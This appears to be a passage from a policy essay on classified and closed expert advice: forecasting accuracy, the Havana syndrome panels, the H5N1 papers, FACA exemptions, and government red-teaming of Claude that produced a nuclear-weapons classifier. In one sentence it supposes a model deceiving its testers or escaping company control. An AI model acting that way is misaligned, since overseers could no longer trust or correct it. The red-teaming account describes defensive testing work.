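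The next forecasts to be scored were about a randomised trial by a research group called Active Site, which tested whether access to language models helped people with practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which followed the trial's results in early 2026, found that superforecasters predicted the outcome more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that this time they had expected the models to help more than they did. Raising every estimate of AI's dangers to make up for past underestimates would have made these forecasts worse.

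Subject experts were more accurate than generalist superforecasters on AI tests but less accurate on the laboratory trial. IFP describes a project with 217 questions about infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3 percent and experts with forecasting experience did best. An agency would benefit from finding such experts, but there are probably few of them, and requiring a clearance would reduce the number further.

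### Catastrophes and questions without clear answers

Scores are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose one panel puts the risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.3 percent a year and another puts it at 1.5 percent. In a year without an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both very close to the perfect score of zero.

Waiting longer would hardly help show which estimate is right. If the true risk stayed at 1.5 percent a year, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic would be 0.985⁵⁰, or 47 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, it would be 86 percent. Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. It would take about 200 years without an epidemic to reject the higher estimate at the usual 5 percent level, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

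Researchers can instead score forecasts of earlier steps, such as test results and laboratory trials, but someone still has to judge how those steps affect the final risk. The institute's forecasters thought that if language models made participants in a future trial five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Forecasters could predict trial results well and still be wrong about the doubling. Secret reports on what terrorist groups have tried and why they failed could improve that judgment, but the resulting estimate would be just as hard to score.

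Other questions have no agreed answer even after the event. Experts may disagree about whether a company has lost control of a model, or whether a model deceived its testers or made a mistake. A panel can partly solve this by defining each outcome in advance, but a definition precise enough for scoring forecasts may leave out much of what officials care about.

The Canadian study covered only unconditional forecasts. About 15 percent of the judgments in the reports were conditional, meaning they were about what would follow if something else happened, and 25 percent were explanations. The central claim of the 2002 Iraq estimate, that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons, would not have counted as a forecast either, because it was about the present. Much of the advice governments want on AI is conditional, such as what will happen if they let a company release a model. If they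 block the release because of a panel's warning, nobody will find out whether the warning was right.

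## Two disputes examined with and without classified access

The Canadian forecasts had no uncleared group to compare them with. But in two scientific disputes, groups with different access examined much the same question. One dispute was about unexplained illnesses among American officials abroad, the other about whether journals should publish risky experiments on bird flu.

### The sounds in Havana

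In late 2016, staff at the US embassy in Cuba began reporting sudden loud noises or pressure in the head, sometimes followed by dizziness, ringing in the ears and trouble thinking. The illness became known as Havana syndrome, although similar reports soon came from other countries. Many people suspected a foreign weapon that used sound or microwaves.

The State Department asked JASON for a quick assessment in 2018. JASON received two days of briefings, eight recordings of the noises, and published and unpublished medical results. It also interviewed one embassy employee. According to JASON's *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018), the recorded noises most likely came from the Indies short-tailed cricket.

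Microwave pulses can make people hear clicks or buzzing inside their heads (the Frey effect), but a microphone does not pick this up. In the case JASON studied most closely, a phone had recorded the noise, which changed when the employee opened or closed the kitchen door. The television and wireless internet were working normally. JASON therefore had high confidence that radio pulses had not produced the recorded signal. It did not claim to be certain of the species of insect, and had medium-to-low confidence in an alternative explanation, worn bearings in a machine.

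JASON also thought that psychological effects might explain important parts of the reported injuries. It could not rule out that an adversary had played harmless sounds to hide some other way of making people ill.

The report was classified Secret until BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy through a Freedom of Information Act request in 2021. Outsiders had already published the same explanation in January 2019, when the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Zapata identified the same cricket from a recording that the Associated Press had made public. The New York Times (2019) reported that when Stubbs played a recording of the cricket in a house, the echoes reproduced the irregular pulses heard in Cuba.

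JASON thanked Stubbs for pointing out a related insect, so the two studies were not fully independent. Still, one public recording and some knowledge of insects were enough to reach JASON's main finding. The classified material seems to have given JASON more recordings and more confidence without changing its answer.

Once JASON's report was public, other scientists could point out its limits. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favoured the microwave explanation, told BuzzFeed News that ordinary recorders cannot capture microwave sounds, so the recordings could not have come from real cases. JASON knew of only one recording made as symptoms began. JASON had probably explained the noises on the recordings, but those noises may have been unrelated to the illnesses.

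### A mostly uncleared committee

The State Department also asked the National Academies about possible causes and treatments. Their report, *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020), names all 19 committee members, most of them medical researchers, and gives their biographies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, chaired the committee. It held public sessions at each of its three meetings, and ten named outsiders reviewed the draft.

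Privacy rules kept the committee from seeing individual medical records, although a few patients described their experiences to members. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had investigated the cases, but the committee did not see the agency's final report until near the end of the committee's work. Two-thirds of the members had no security clearance, and the committee used little classified material.

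In December 2020 the committee reported that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, was the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered, especially for patients whose illness began suddenly with a sound or pressure that seemed to come from one direction. It gave no probability and did not examine who might have used such energy or whether a suitable device existed. It urged the government to have cleared experts follow up with full access to the evidence.

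The committee never received JASON's 2018 report, although the same department had commissioned both studies. A spokesperson declined to tell BuzzFeed News why. Classification does not fully explain it, since about a third of the members had clearances. JASON's findings might not have changed the committee's conclusion, because most of the patients whose cases the committee found hardest to explain had made no recordings. But members would at least have had to answer JASON's objections to microwaves.

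### Two cleared panels disagree

In 2021 the State Department consulted JASON again, and the intelligence agencies set up their own expert panel. Both groups used highly classified material, so comparing them shows how far experts can differ even when all of them have clearances.

JASON received reports of nearly 200 incidents and preliminary, combined test results for 65 people in a National Institutes of Health (NIH) study. In *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022), it found ordinary explanations, such as noisy appliances, colds and headaches, for all but 20 to 30 incidents. It had high confidence that sound from a distance was not a cause. It thought short radio pulses were an unlikely cause of the remaining incidents but could not exclude them. The State Department released a redacted version of the report in February 2022.

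All members of the agencies' expert panel held Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented intelligence. They received more than 1,000 classified documents and dozens of briefings. They still could not see some patients' medical information, and they had limited access to investigators' files because the panel's task did not include finding a culprit.

The panel focused on the cases hardest to explain. It concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy, particularly at radio frequencies, could plausibly account for them, and that ultrasound could too if the source was close to the victim. When the summary came out in February 2022, Lillis reported in *US intelligence community report says ‘pulsed electromagnetic energy’ could cause Havana Syndrome* that the panel had not reached a definite verdict on the cause.

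The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the full report in March 2023 after a lawsuit, but redacted much of it, including the panel members' biographies (ODNI, 2023). Relman has since disclosed that he served on this panel and chaired the National Academies committee, so the two groups' similar findings were not independent.

The panel called a mechanism plausible if every member agreed that there was at least some credible evidence for five things:

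- someone could hide a source that produced the energy
- the energy could reach the victim
- it could enter the body
- it could have biological effects
- those effects could explain the symptoms

No other evidence could exclude the mechanism either. A mechanism can pass this test and still be improbable, so the panel's "plausible" did not necessarily contradict JASON's "unlikely".

However, the two groups disagreed, mainly about electromagnetic signals. Members met for four hours on January 11, 2022, and traced this disagreement to two issues, both of which ODNI blacked out. Outsiders therefore know that two expert groups with high-level access differed on the central question, but not exactly why.

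In the published parts of the reports, JASON wrote that nobody had established how such radio waves could cause lasting brain damage without also heating the skin, while the expert panel thought very short pulses might do so but wanted more research. The panel also gave weight to blood tests from a small number of patients, in which proteins linked to nerve damage rose after an incident and then fell. JASON found no compelling evidence of brain injury in the NIH results. Much of this depends on physics and medicine that scientists without clearances could assess.

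Readers can check some of the panel's figures themselves. It estimated that a dish one metre wide transmitting 1 watt could deliver about 1 watt per square metre at a distance of 50 metres. The Frey effect needs about 100 watts per square metre, and an effect like a concussion might need 10 million. The transmitter would therefore need 10 megawatts during each pulse. With ten pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second:

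average power = 10,000,000 watts × 0.000001 seconds × 10 per second = 100 watts

The panel gave 1 watt, apparently by mistake. A battery could supply either amount, so the panel's conclusion that a portable device was possible does not depend on this figure. But nobody outside government could have noticed the discrepancy if ODNI had redacted the passage.

According to ODNI, the expert panel attributed all its differences from the National Academies committee to the two groups' tasks, expertise and information, and none to different readings of the same evidence. Several differences clearly came from the task. For example, the committee had not considered ultrasound or the size of a possible device. The panel's conclusion that a device could be hidden may have relied partly on secret files, but the panel also cited published work on high-power transmitters.

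### From a possible cause to a culprit

A device could exist even if nobody had used it on American officials. In *Statement from DNI Haines and DCIA Burns* (2022), the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director described the expert panel's work on mechanisms as complementary to a separate analysis of who might be responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence experts*, a CIA-led report in January 2022 had cast doubt on whether a foreign government was behind the illnesses.

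Seven intelligence agencies published a declassified version of their joint assessment in March 2023. Five judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. They had access to intelligence about adversaries that the expert panel had not used. They also drew on JASON's review of the NIH data, which, in words quoted by HSToday, did not show "a consistent set of physical injuries".

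In an update released in January 2025, five agencies kept that view and two changed theirs, both with low confidence. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of people. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. Outsiders could see how the two agencies' judgments had changed, but not the secret intelligence about foreign weapons research that had changed them.

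| Group | Evidence it used | Main answer | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2018 | Eight recordings, medical results, government briefings | Recorded noises were most likely crickets | 2021, redacted |
| National Academies | Published research, talks with some patients, little classified material | Pulsed radio energy was the most plausible mechanism considered | December 2020 |
| JASON, 2021 | Nearly 200 incident reports, NIH data, classified material | Pulsed radio energy was unlikely but possible in a few cases | February 2022, redacted |
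| Agencies' expert panel | Over 1,000 classified documents, medical data, patients | Pulsed radio energy was plausible in the hardest cases | Summary in February 2022, redacted report in 2023 |
| Seven agencies, 2023 | Intelligence on adversaries, medical research | Five thought an adversary very unlikely | March 2023, declassified version |
| Seven agencies, 2025 | Newer intelligence as well | Five unchanged, two less sure | January 2025, declassified version |

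In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, withdrew both joint assessments. Her office said the assessments had selectively excluded evidence, misrepresented sources and relied on an "ethically flawed medical study", according to *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings* (Nava, 2026). The NIH had stopped its study in 2024 after an internal investigation found that some participants had felt pressured to take part. Coercion is a serious ethical breach and could have affected who joined the study, but it does not by itself make the test results wrong.

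Withdrawing the assessments did not establish that an adversary was responsible. The agencies' conclusion may have been mistaken if the evidence they left out was good, or right if it was weak, but the public cannot tell which because the disputed material remains secret. A change of director can therefore reverse the official position without giving outsiders any better way to judge it.

Other parts of the government have also moved towards taking the possibility of a weapon seriously. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the Pentagon announced in July that it had paid nearly $3 million to affected staff and had put "Directed Energy" in the name of its investigating team. In December a House committee accused the intelligence agencies of trying for years to play down the cases, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege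 federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. By then more than 1,400 federal officials had reported symptoms. Neither the payments nor the accusations are evidence of what made people ill.

Classified access does not explain the answers in the table very well. The mostly uncleared National Academies committee and the fully cleared expert panel both favoured radio energy, while JASON, which also had classified access, doubted it. The choice of cases probably mattered more. JASON began with every report it received and explained most of them away, whereas the expert panel set out to explain the strangest ones. The expert panel spoke to patients, while JASON relied on written accounts in 2021. The groups also worked at different times, as the number of reports grew from a few dozen to more than a thousand.

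### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as substitutes for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Publishing them might help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, but it might also help someone make a dangerous virus.

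The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board was an open advisory committee under FACA, but it discussed the manuscripts in private. In November 2011 its members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials hoped to share those details with scientists and health agencies that needed them, but had no working system for doing so.

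In February 2012, 22 people met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and, contrary to the American board, recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. Most of them were flu specialists, and both Fouchier and Kawaoka took part, so the group knew more about flu than the board did but also had a stronger interest in publication.

The American board met again on March 29 and 30. Members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the two lead scientists and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's after some further revision. The board said it changed its position because the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable someone to misuse the research in ways that endanger public health. It also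 cited new evidence that knowledge of the mutations could improve surveillance.

Michael Osterholm, a public health specialist on the board, complained in an April letter to the NIH that the organisers had arranged a one-sided agenda designed to produce the result they got. He wrote that members had heard from the scientists who wanted to publish, but not from independent flu experts who might have challenged them. NIH officials rejected the accusation and defended the meeting.

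Osterholm had reason to worry about the arrangements, because the NIH had funded both experiments and ran the board's office. The six votes against Fouchier's paper do not answer the complaint about missing witnesses. They show that the organisers did not control everyone's judgment, but even independent-minded members can judge only what they hear. The public learned of the dispute because someone leaked the letter.

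No one can say how much the classified briefing changed the result. The papers had changed since November, and the scientists had corrected some alarming impressions of how deadly their viruses were. The government had also just adopted a new policy for overseeing such research, and members knew more about the practical and legal obstacles to sharing details only with selected people.

The same members voted on both papers after hearing the same briefing, so the briefing alone cannot explain why they agreed about one and split over the other. The Geneva group also supported full publication without having attended that briefing, which shows that people could reach the board's new position without it. The briefing may still have persuaded a few members who would otherwise have voted against Fouchier's paper.

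Both papers appeared by the end of June 2012, so outside scientists could judge the research and compare it with the board's published reasons, but they could not assess what intelligence officials had told the board about who might misuse it. No known attack has used the papers, but this does not prove that publication was safe.

The bird flu case allows a better comparison than Havana syndrome in one respect, because largely the same people considered the same research before and after the briefing. The briefing's effect is still unknown because so much else changed in those four months. The board could have isolated that effect by voting privately after hearing the scientists and again after hearing the intelligence officials.

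## Who can check advice given in secret

The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so outsiders learned its members' names, votes and reasons even though it met in private. Congress, inspectors general and the courts may still be able to examine the work of a committee that is exempt from the Act, but they see different parts of it and can tell the public only some of what they find.

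### Seven committees without names

In November 2013 Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for its latest report to Congress on outside advisers. Six days later he received the *2013 Annual Report on Advisory Intelligence Committees* (2013), which describes seven committees that the director had exempted from FACA. ODNI had blacked out all the members' names, but the Federation of American Scientists found some of them elsewhere, mostly in members' own online biographies.

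| Committee | Subject | Members the Federation could name |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Advisory Group | Policy, technology and industry practice | Three |
| National Counterterrorism Center board | Counterterrorism, including radicalisation | Three |
| National Counterproliferation Center board | Spread of dangerous weapons | None |
| Homeland Security and Law Enforcement Partners Board | Needs of state, local and tribal agencies | None |
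| Advanced Technology Board | Science, engineering, social sciences and humanities | One |
| Financial Sector Advisory Board | Financial intelligence | One |
| Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies | Surveillance, security and privacy | All five |

The director had to give Congress reasons for each exemption, and gave the same two every time: the committee's meetings would deal with properly classified matters, and its records might reveal information that could damage national security. These reasons are easy to believe for a board on weapons proliferation but less obviously true for one that advised on what local police forces needed, and the repeated wording does not explain the difference.

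ODNI withheld the names under Freedom of Information Act exemptions for personal privacy and for information that other laws protect, such as the identities of its personnel. It even blacked out the names of the five members of the surveillance review group, whom the White House had already announced.

Congress replaced the annual report in 2014. According to Counsel Stack's *Notification of establishment of advisory committee*, the director must now notify the House and Senate intelligence committees of each advisory committee he creates, including its subject, its members and the reasons for any exemption. Legislators may get the names sooner, but someone like Aftergood no longer has a yearly list to request. If Jay Clayton, the current director, set up an exempt panel on AI, the two committees would learn who was on it, but the law would not require him to send them the panel's advice.

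### The case for exemption

ODNI's general counsel, Robert Litt, told senators that the power to exempt committees would let the director "take full advantage of the collective experience and wisdom" of outside experts, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. If a panel can't be closed, the agency may have no outside panel. Foreign spies could use a public list of members to choose whose computers to break into, and even the agenda of a closed meeting can reveal what an agency is worried about. Some experts would probably decline to serve if these details were public.

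A federal appeals court accepted much of this argument in a case about the presidential commission that investigated the Iraq estimate. The commission held closed meetings but issued statements afterwards, kept a public reading room with agendas and summaries, and published most of its final report. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a private group, requested the minutes and other unclassified records and sued when the commission did not reply.

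The case depended on the word "utilized". FACA covers committees "established or utilized" by the government, and exempts those "established or utilized" by the CIA. Courts had read the word narrowly when deciding which committees the Act covers, requiring that the government manage or control the group. The government wanted the word in the exemption to have its ordinary, much broader meaning of "put to use".

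In *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation v. Pray*, Judge Ginsburg (2008) concluded that a committee does not become exempt just because the CIA later chooses to use its report, but that it can be exempt without being under the CIA's control. Control is not required because Congress wanted to protect the agency's sources, methods, organisation and personnel, and without an exemption the CIA's duty of secrecy might prevent it from using advisory committees at all. President Bush had created the commission in this case to examine intelligence on weapons, including how the CIA gathered it, and had told the agency to use the results. The court therefore found the commission clearly exempt and did not say exactly where the limits lay.

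Ginsburg added that applying FACA to this commission would probably be unconstitutional, because it advised the president on foreign relations and defence, and he needs such advice to be confidential. By this reasoning, a presidential panel on how well the agencies track China's AI programmes would probably be exempt. To be exempt, a panel on whether a commercial model is safe to release would need a stronger connection to the CIA than the agency reading its advice.

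The government has a strong case for exempting committees that deal mainly with secrets, but the exemption is broader than it needs to be. FACA already lets an agency close meetings and withhold classified records. The exemption also removes the requirement for a fair balance of viewpoints, and removing it does nothing to protect secrets. Congress could let the director hide a panel's membership from the public but still require the panel to be balanced, and the intelligence committees could check that it is.

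### The commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise the president and Congress. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and senior managers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies had a stake in what the government bought.

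According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, always in private and without public notice. By November 2019 the commission had also received almost 200 private briefings without publishing an agenda or minutes (EPIC, 2019). EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, then sued on September 27, 2019.

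The government argued that the commission was not an "agency", the only kind of body that the Freedom of Information Act covers. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on December 3, 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The Act's definition of an agency includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had described the commission that way. In the law that set up the commission, Congress also created a cyber security commission and explicitly exempted that one from the Act. The government also warned that disclosure might intrude on the president's powers. McFadden replied that such doubts can affect how a court reads an ambiguous law, but that this law was clear.

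After losing its argument that the commission was not an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this on June 1 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another opinion by McFadden. The Freedom of Information Act defines "agency" more broadly than FACA does. Because the commission could not make binding decisions or compel testimony, it was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act but not under FACA, and could therefore also be an advisory committee. It met FACA's definition of one because Congress had set it up by statute to make recommendations to the president. Congress had exempted other bodies from FACA, both in the law that created the commission and in a later one that extended its life, but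 never the commission.

As a fallback, the government argued that FACA excludes groups made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. McFadden found that the members were neither permanent nor part-time, because they served for the life of a temporary body, had other jobs and met only occasionally. Citing an earlier case, he warned that agencies could easily avoid FACA if they were allowed to put private citizens on the payroll for a short time. This part of the ruling matters for AI because the government often appoints outside experts as temporary employees, but the ruling does not bind other district judges.

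### What the rulings changed

The court ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The table shows what outsiders could see at each stage.

| | Meetings | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Private, acknowledged afterwards | Reports that Congress had required |
| From January 2020 | Still private | Past records on request, with redactions |
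| From July 2020 | Public notice and live video | Continuing publication as well |

The commission made fourteen releases of records to EPIC by the end of February 2021. The April 2020 release gave outsiders their first look at the private working groups. Emails showed that Schmidt had close relationships with members of Congress, and that his financial disclosure form was 38 pages long, while most are no more than a dozen (EPIC, 2021). These facts help outsiders decide where to look for bias, though they don't prove that his advice was biased.

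At its first public meeting, on July 20, 2020, the commission unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). Members submitted the resulting 198-page document two days later, DLA Piper (2020) reported, so they must have done most of the work in advance. The audience probably saw little of how they reached their decisions. The next round was less of a formality, as members approved 71 recommendations but held back those on malign information for more discussion, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Approves 71 Recommendations to Boost U.S. AI Strategy*.

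It is hard to show that openness changed the commission's advice. Its 2019 interim report did not endorse EPIC's calls for transparency and action against algorithmic bias. The final report, which members approved on March 1, 2021, recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to propose legal limits. EPIC welcomed some of this but complained that the commission had proposed no binding limits of its own and had not supported a ban on autonomous weapons.

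The commission may have been moving in that direction anyway. It had started a project on the ethical use of AI in 2019, and at its first public meeting it approved a document, presumably drafted mostly in private, that proposed standards for responsible AI. It also said that its engagements had influenced its recommendations for the first quarter of 2020, before the FACA ruling (Federal Register, 2020). Nobody knows what its fifteen members would have recommended if EPIC had lost.

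The commission used secret information despite its openness. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) notes that its members received classified briefings. The law that created the commission required public reports but allowed a classified annex. The government and EPIC settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

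### An exempt group that criticised the government

The surveillance review group on ODNI's 2013 list was in the opposite legal position. President Obama announced the group that August, after Edward Snowden leaked files on the National Security Agency's surveillance. Obama also promised that his administration would be transparent. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, exempted the group from FACA because it would discuss classified matters. People who attended its early meetings told reporters that nothing classified had come up. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warned readers not to expect the final report soon.

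The White House published *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* on December 18, 2013. The report made 46 recommendations, many of them unwelcome to the intelligence agencies. The presidential review group that wrote it included a former deputy director of the CIA and three law professors, and had studied classified evidence on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The group concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government should stop storing the records itself. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

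Like the physicists who studied beam weapons, the group had seen the secret evidence, so officials could not dismiss it for lacking access. It was independent and critical despite its clearances and its exemption from FACA.

However, the circumstances were unusual because Snowden had already made the programme public, the president had promised a review to restore trust, and reporters knew who the members were. Suppressing the report would have caused a scandal. The other six committees on ODNI's list did not get this attention, and the public does not know whether they criticised anyone.

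The AI commission, by contrast, had a legal duty to be open but met in private until a court intervened. In practice, a president's willingness to publish can matter more than a committee's legal status. But EPIC was able to enforce the commission's duty in about eight months, whereas nobody could have used FACA to make the White House release the review group's report.

### Substitutes for public scrutiny

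If the public cannot examine a panel's advice, other people may be able to do so on its behalf.

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Secret files, usually after asking for them | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Unclassified findings; classified ones after a difficult procedure |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Documents, by subpoena | Unclassified reports and summaries |
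| Judges in disclosure cases | Withheld records, in private if necessary | Release of records that no exemption covers | Their rulings |
| Cleared readers of a classified annex | The annex | Nothing | Nothing from the annex |
| Historians, after declassification | Whatever the government releases | Nothing, except through the courts | Everything they receive |

The congressional committees have the strongest powers. The Senate committee's 2004 report on Iraq revealed much of what is publicly known about the argument over the aluminium tubes. But that inquiry followed a war, and the committees have small staffs and many agencies to watch. They can vote to publish classified information, though they have rarely tried, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. Legislators who discover privately that a panel has misjudged an AI model may be unable to explain the mistake to outside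 scientists who could confirm it.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can look at problems before they become disasters. They mostly check whether officials obeyed the law and spent money properly, and few have the staff to judge whether a panel was right about a model's abilities. In May 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general warned that investing more in using AI than in overseeing it could lead to "an accountability deficit", in a passage that EPIC quotes. The director of national intelligence can stop an investigation by this inspector general to protect vital security interests, but must give Congress the reasons. Inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs, and President Trump dismissed about 17 at once in January 2025.

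A classified annex keeps most of a report public and is probably the best of these arrangements when a panel has only a few secrets to protect. It works only if the panel is honest about how far the annex supports its public conclusions. A cleared reader who finds that the annex contradicts those conclusions can complain only to other people with clearances.

Declassification usually comes too late to affect the decision, as it did with Team B's report and JASON's study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. If the government declassifies a report on a 2026 AI model in 2042, historians may learn a lot from it, but the decision about whether to release the model will be long past.

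### The lawsuit over the AI framework

Outsiders can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers most agencies whether or not they use an advisory committee. The wait can be long. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

Executive Order 14409 required a voluntary framework under which AI companies submit models to the government before release. Officials completed it by early August 2026 but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The non-profit sued four agencies on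 September 1 to obtain the framework's text, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal basis for the arrangement.

The government released 132 pages within two weeks. The AI commentator Gary Marcus thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. They included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

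The government cited three exemptions for that document, one of which covers only classified information. Citing that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless part of the document is classified or someone classified it later. Another exemption covers internal government deliberations, which fits poorly with finished rules that officials meant to share with companies. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply, although judges usually defer to the government on what is classified.

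## Government testing of frontier AI in classified settings

The case for leaving an assessment to people with clearances is strongest when the test is whether an AI model could reveal how to build nuclear weapons. Testers need the government's knowledge of how to build them, and a judge is unlikely to make the government publish that knowledge, though one may still make it publish its rules for testing models.

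A physicist without a clearance can check a model's detailed answer to a weapon design question against textbooks, but the most dangerous answers are not in any textbook. Neither the physicist nor the model's developer could tell whether such an answer was a correct secret or a convincing mistake. Publishing the results could also do harm, because it would confirm to readers which answers were correct.

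The usual worries about closed panels matter less in classified model testing. Groups pool facts badly when a question has no agreed answer, but a weapons designer can check the model's answer against one the government already knows is correct. The designers could still share a mistaken view of how much the model's answer would help someone in practice.

### The nuclear filter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration in April 2024. The agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (trying to draw dangerous answers out of it) in a secure environment. Axios published the first public report of these tests, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, in November 2024. A month earlier, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

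The agency's staff then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced the result in August 2025.

Anthropic created more than 300 prompts to test the classifier, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

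Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its figures give a good idea. All the errors were weapons prompts that the classifier missed, so if h is the share of weapons prompts in the test:

(1 − 0.948)h = 1 − 0.962, which gives h ≈ 0.73

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless prompts, the probability that it flags none of the 80 is (1 − f)⁸⁰. That probability is still 5 percent when f is 3.7 percent, so the test could not rule out a false alarm rate of about 3 percent.

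Even a far lower false-positive rate would matter, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In ten million conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of its flags would be false.

Anthropic has tested the classifier on a portion of real conversations. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no error rates.

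The agency could not share everything it knew with Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The agency's experts, who were best able to recognise a nuclear secret, therefore judged invented prompts, while Anthropic's staff judged real conversations, presumably without the classified knowledge. If the classifier missed a dangerous conversation, probably nobody who could recognise it would see it.

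The public learned less than either partner. Anthropic did not publish the list of signs, the test prompts, or the findings from the year of red teaming. Outsiders know how the classifier scored but cannot examine the test, and they do not know whether Claude could have revealed a secret. Still, the agency turned classified knowledge into something that engineers could use and that Anthropic could offer to other companies.

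### How CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce test models

Testers of other dangers can often rely on public knowledge. In 2026 one of the main hacking tests at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, consisted of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, each supplied with its patch. A classified test could add flaws known to the government but not to the public.

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and became CAISSI in autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

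CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

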